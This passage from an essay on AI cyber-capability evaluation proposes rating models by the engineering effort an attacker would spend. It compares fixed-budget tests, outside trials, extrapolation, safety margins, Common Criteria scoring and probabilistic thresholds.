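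Accounting for future engineering can also give a developer reason to hold back a model that would help defenders. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced tools, and AISI agrees that downloadable models have real benefits, such as keeping sensitive data on a user's own machines. A developer that overestimates how much future engineering will add to a model's capabilities would withhold those benefits unnecessarily.

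At present, though, tests of downloadable models are more likely to underestimate what the models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the ones it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The developer of a hosted model could correct a small underestimate later. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for additional safety testing. Armadin says it needed twice that long to surpass the public benchmarks, and GLM-5.3's users can keep improving their systems for as long as they like.

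## Ways to rate a model at several levels of engineering effort

A single score is a poor summary of a model whose users keep building better systems around it. A developer could instead report what the model can do after a week, a few months and several years of engineering, and match each result to the attackers who could do that much engineering. Tools that only a state could build would then count toward the rating for states but not the rating for novices.

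### Performance as a function of effort

Let C(e) be the best score anyone could get from a model by spending effort e on the system around it. C(e) can't fall as e rises, because someone with more time can always build the system that takes less effort and stop there. So to decide whether a model crosses a threshold T for an attacker who can spend up to effort B, it's enough to check whether C(B) is at least T.

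A single set of runs can show how a model scores at several spending limits. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models in one simple agent on 39 Cybench challenges, with a limit on spending per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive downloadable model, solved 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Counting only the solutions from those runs that cost $0.80 or less gave a score of 76.1%. Extra spending made much less difference in defensive work. When the same model investigated recorded security incidents, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. However, these limits cover payments for running the model, while the dispute is mostly about engineering.

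Suppose a model scores 30 after one expert-week of work on the system around it, 55 after two expert-months and 75 after two expert-years. The threshold is 70. A novice can manage the equivalent of one expert-week, a criminal group has six expert-months, and a state has ten expert-years. Later, the builders of the system that took two expert-years publish it, and an expert needs two weeks to install a copy.

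| Attacker (invented) | Budget | Score before publication | Crosses 70? | Score after publication | Crosses 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 expert-week | 30 | No | 30 | No |
| Criminal group | 6 expert-months | 55 to 75, perhaps 64 | Probably not | At least 75 | Yes |
| State | 10 expert-years | At least 75 | Yes | At least 75 | Yes |

The criminal group's first score is uncertain because nobody measured the model at six months. If each doubling of effort between two months and two years adds the same number of points, the group scores about 64, and the model reaches 70 after roughly 13 expert-months. But the score may not rise that steadily, and one good tool in the third month could raise the group's score above 70.

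After publication, the criminal group crosses the threshold with more than five months to spare, even though the model hasn't changed. The novice will cross it too once someone packages the system so that it installs in an afternoon. A developer that publishes a curve like this should therefore date it.

The scores also include whatever the attacker could have done with an older model. A second curve for the best available alternative shows the new model's uplift, either as the points it adds at a given level of effort or as the effort it saves in reaching a given score. The effort saved may be more informative when the attacker is a state that could reach the score anyway.

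At least one AI developer, Magic, already defines its cyber threshold partly by how much effort a model saves an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, quotes the threshold. One criterion is that the model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. Another is that a talented attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, three months and $1 million of computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator can work with that budget but still needs a number for "substantial".

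### Estimating what a laboratory can't afford to measure

Some rules already direct evaluators to account for an attacker's resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's rule that evaluators should extrapolate their elicitation resources to those of the actors in the threat model. The review credits the developer for this but calls for more detail on those resources.

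A developer could also try to put in more effort than the attacker would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes this as probably too conservative but leaves open how much effort is enough. Exceeding a state's effort would also cost too much. The developer therefore has to measure the model's performance at low levels of effort and estimate it at higher levels. There are four main ways to do this.

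**Fixed-budget tests** give evaluators with a stated level of skill a set amount of time and computing. Wei and colleagues' $36 experiment is a small example. They ruled out outside help because it would have been unclear whether the model or the helper had caused the improvement. The European standard EN 17640 is a precedent from product security. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a catalogue summary from iTeh Standards, describes how the standard sets skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task needs.

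Other evaluators can repeat such a test, and they know in advance what it will require. But it measures only the part of the curve that the budget covers. Someone who has built hacking agents before also gets more done in a month than someone who hasn't, so two laboratories with the same budget can get different scores. Refusals can distort the results even more. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the challenges, far fewer than DeepSeek v4 Flash, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts.

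**Trials by outside specialists** can test a model at higher levels of engineering effort. A developer could give several teams the same model and the same six months, then take the best result. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, already commits signatories to giving independent evaluators free access to released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than another. Signatories also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. However, this access is for monitoring after release, so the results come too late for the first rating.

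Outside trials take a lot of expert time. Five teams of four people working for six months use ten expert-years, as much as the state in the example has. But each team puts only two expert-years into its system, which isn't equivalent to putting all ten into one. The best specialists may also work for companies that don't want to reveal how their platforms work. If a team brings its own platform, the developer has to count the work that went into it, because an attacker without the platform would need far longer to get the same score. Each team that receives a version of the model with few safeguards also creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse it.

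**Extrapolation** takes almost no extra work, but the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the developer in the example has only the first two measurements, 30 after a week and 55 after two months, a gain of about 8 points for each doubling of effort. If the gain per doubling stays the same, the model reaches 84 after two years and 102 after ten, which is impossible on a scale of 100.

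A curve that levels off avoids this. Wei and colleagues cite a formula for repeated attempts, in which the share of tasks solved after k attempts is roughly

exp(−a × k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive numbers chosen to fit the data. If the developer borrows this formula and replaces attempts with weeks of engineering, it fits the same two measurements exactly and predicts 77 after two years and 85 after ten. With a threshold of 80, the two methods would disagree about the two-year system, and the cheap measurements couldn't show which was right.

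The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every task, which may be false. Neither method can predict how much a new idea will improve performance. For example, someone extrapolating from GPT-4 Turbo's repeated attempts with Meta's original prompt would have missed most of the improvement from Naptime's tools.

**A safety margin** is an allowance that the developer adds to the measured score. The European Commission's chapter requires one that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could base the margin's size on how far its past scores fell short. In an invented example, outside systems eventually beat a developer's own scores for five earlier models by 4, 7, 9, 12 and 22 points, and the new model scores 55 in the developer's tests. Adding the average gap, about 11 points, gives 66,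 which is below the threshold of 70, but adding the largest gap gives 77, which is above it.

Using the largest gap is safer, but it makes the rating depend on a single earlier model. The known gaps also leave out systems that attackers or companies kept private, so even the largest may be too small. A margin that suits one test may not suit another. ARTEMIS had a large advantage over CyAgent on a live network but hardly any on Cybench, so a margin based on Cybench would have been far too small for the network.

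These methods work better together. A developer could run fixed-budget tests at several levels of effort, have outside teams check the result at the highest level, extrapolate a short distance beyond that level, and set the margin based on how wrong its earlier extrapolations were. The resulting estimate for ten expert-years would still be rough, but anyone could see which part was measured.

### How the Common Criteria score an attack

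Laboratories that certify security products have a similar problem, because they can't try every attack that a state could. The Common Criteria (2022), an international method for evaluating products such as smartcards and operating systems, handle it by estimating how much effort each attack needs. They call this the attack potential and score it on five factors:

| Factor | Least demanding | Most demanding |
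|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Less than a day | More than six months |
| Expertise | A layman | Experts in several different fields |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | Secrets known to only a few people |
| Access to the target | Unlimited, with no risk of detection | At least a month, or at least 100 samples of the product |
| Equipment | Standard tools | Specially made tools |

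The evaluator gives each factor points. According to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, time contributes up to 19, knowledge of the target up to 11, access up to 10 and expertise up to 8. The overall result falls into one of five bands, from Basic to Beyond High. A certificate then states which attackers the product resists. At the strictest level, the product resists attackers with High potential, and only attackers with Beyond High potential could exploit any remaining weaknesses.

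The Common Criteria rate the product under attack, but an evaluator can adapt their method to rate a model as a tool for attacking, by asking how much effort it would take to build a system in which the model reaches the threshold. Time and expertise apply unchanged, and equipment becomes computing and specialist software. Knowledge of the target could become inside knowledge of the model, such as how the developer trained it. Access could mean an ordinary account, a vetted account or a copy of the weights, and an attacker whose account the developer bans after a week has much less time to work.

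The Common Criteria also recognise that expertise or software can replace time, and evaluators count the combination that takes less effort. This approach suits models well, because computing can replace some expert work. An evaluator who counted only expert-months would overestimate how hard an attack is for a group with little expertise and a large computing budget. Product evaluators also often estimate the effort of a full attack instead of carrying it out, as long as they write down their reasons. A developer that estimates the results a state could get would therefore be following established practice.

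The smartcard version of the method, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), scores finding an attack separately from using it, since using it can become much easier once someone publishes a script. Similarly, running a copy of an engineered system can be much easier than building it. But the smartcard method adds the two scores together. For a model, that would count two years of work as part of every later user's effort, even though someone else had already done it.

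The Common Criteria's point values can't be applied directly to models. The Common Criteria describe them as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators are expected to adjust them for different technologies. The time scale also stops too early, because seven months and ten years get the same points, and an evaluator comparing criminals with states needs to distinguish between those durations.

The method also rates one attack on one product, but a model can attack many products. GlobalPlatform's slides describe the scaling of attacks as catastrophic and note that the method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts. Both matter more for a model, because a state that has built a good system can use it against a new target every day. The effort score would have to be accompanied by a separate estimate of how many targets the system could attack.

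Product evaluators face a problem similar to the elicitation gap. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, which certifies products under the Common Criteria, asks evaluators to report remaining weaknesses only one band above the level they tested. It explains that they typically won't recognise weaknesses that need a much stronger attacker. Similarly, an AI developer that has tested a model with two months of engineering can probably say something useful about what six months would achieve, but much less about ten years.

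### Four rating designs

A developer could use these estimates in at least four ways. They differ in cost, how easy they are to game, whether outsiders could use them to compare developers, and how much they help in choosing safeguards.

| Design | Cost | Main opening for gaming | Comparing developers | Choosing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating with a margin | Low | Choosing a small margin | Poor unless they use the same margin | Shows whether to act, but not against whom |
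| Separate ratings by attacker | High | Choosing convenient budgets | Good with shared budgets and tests | Matches safeguards to attackers |
| Probabilistic threshold | High at first, lower for updates | Adjusting estimates that nobody can check | Good only with shared assumptions | Weighs likelihood and harm together |
| Re-rating after an outside result | Low | Keeping the test private | Good with a public test | Shows when to look again |

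**One rating with a margin** is closest to what developers do now. It requires one good measurement and a margin, and it gives staff a single answer. But in the invented record above, the model is below the threshold with a margin of 11 and above it with a margin of 22, so a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer 11. Choosing the margin before the test would help. Publishing the measured score and the margin separately would also help, because outsiders could then apply their own margin.

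A single rating also doesn't show which attackers are dangerous. In the worked example, the model is at first dangerous only when the state uses it. If the developer knows only that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer may focus on stopping novices, who can't yet do much with the model, and neglect protecting the weights.

**Separate ratings by attacker** would cover the novice, the criminal group and the state individually, perhaps with budgets based on RAND's five categories. In the example, before publication, the developer needs to protect the weights strongly and monitor long automated tasks closely, but can give ordinary users fairly open access. After publication, the criminal group crosses the threshold, so the developer has to tighten ordinary access too. The developer can't always tell which accounts belong to a state, so it still has to choose some safeguards with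 the strongest attacker in mind, but it can see which attackers each restriction would affect.

The extra measurements make this design expensive. The measurement at the state's budget level is the most expensive and also gives the weakest estimate. Developers could game the ratings if they chose the budgets. If a model reaches the threshold after 13 expert-months, a developer that gives a criminal group a budget of 12 gets a better rating than one that gives it 14. An outside body should therefore set the budgets before anyone runs the tests. Even then, ratings would be comparable only if developers used the same tasks and evaluators of similar skill.

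**Probabilistic thresholds** are based on how likely a model is to lead to serious harm, rather than whether it can reach a certain score. Jackson and colleagues criticise existing thresholds for using yes-or-no limits and words such as "meaningful", and for not saying whether the user is a novice or an expert. They propose Bayesian networks, which link variables such as an attacker's skill and the quality of defences. For each variable, the network gives the probability of each possible value, given the variables that influence it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

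A very simple version of the worked example shows how this could work. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of a severe attack in the next year. All the following probabilities are invented:

- **Criminal group:** there is a 50% chance that it tries, a 30% chance that six months of engineering gets it past the threshold, and a 20% chance that it then succeeds. Multiplying these gives 3%.
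- **State:** it can already get past the threshold. There is a 10% chance that it tries and a 40% chance that it then succeeds, which gives 4%.

If the two are independent, the chance of at least one severe attack is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96), or about 6.9%, which is over the limit. When the two-year system becomes public, the criminal group's 30% becomes 100% and the total rises to 13.6%, which can be calculated without testing the model again. Unlike a yes-or-no rating, this design can also account for uncertainty about the six-month score.

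But if the chance that the state tries is 4% instead of 10%, the original total falls to about 4.6%, just under the limit. Nobody has the evidence to show that 10% is a better estimate than 4%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts often disagree, and that a network goes out of date if nobody maintains it. They also accept that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable, and that statistics can't settle it.

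*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds and justifying why reaching one makes the threat more likely. That seems the better basis for the rating, because other evaluators can repeat a capability test, unlike a guess about a government's intentions. The probabilities are more useful afterwards for comparing safeguards, because a developer can vary one and see how much the total changes. In the example, a safeguard that halves the criminal group's chance of success after publication reduces the total from 13.6% to 8.8%, while one that halves the state's reduces it only to 11.8%.

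**Re-rating after an outside result** requires the developer to reconsider the rating when someone else's system scores higher than the developer's own tests did by a set amount. Some time-based rules already exist. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should repeat their search of public databases for new vulnerabilities if the last search was 30 days or more before the final version of the report. Under the European Commission's broader chapter, developers who sign the code agree to run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life and to report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting its risks would no longer hold. A developer could list "an outside system scores 10 points above ours" as one such condition.

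This design costs the developer little, because outsiders pay for most of the engineering. It works only if outsiders can run the same test as the developer. XBOW's results with GPT-5 couldn't have triggered a re-rating, because XBOW and OpenAI used different tasks. A developer could avoid re-rating its model by keeping its tests private. If the tests are public, outsiders could cause false alarms by training their systems on them. An independent body could solve both problems by holding the tasks and running outside systems on them. But attackers won't submit their systems, so the lack of a trigger doesn't show that the old rating is still right.

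The trigger also has to be larger than the noise between runs. If a test has 40 tasks and a system has an independent 50% chance of passing each one, two runs will differ by 10 percentage points or more about two times in five. With 400 tasks, a difference that large would be very rare.

It would make more sense for the developer to reassess the model when an outside result closes, say, half the gap between the developer's own score and the threshold than when it improves on that score by a fixed number of points. A 15-point improvement from 30 to 45 leaves the model well below a threshold of 70, while a 5-point improvement from 66 to 71 takes it across. For a model that scored 55, the developer would reassess at 62.5, when there may still be time to tighten access before a better system reaches 70.
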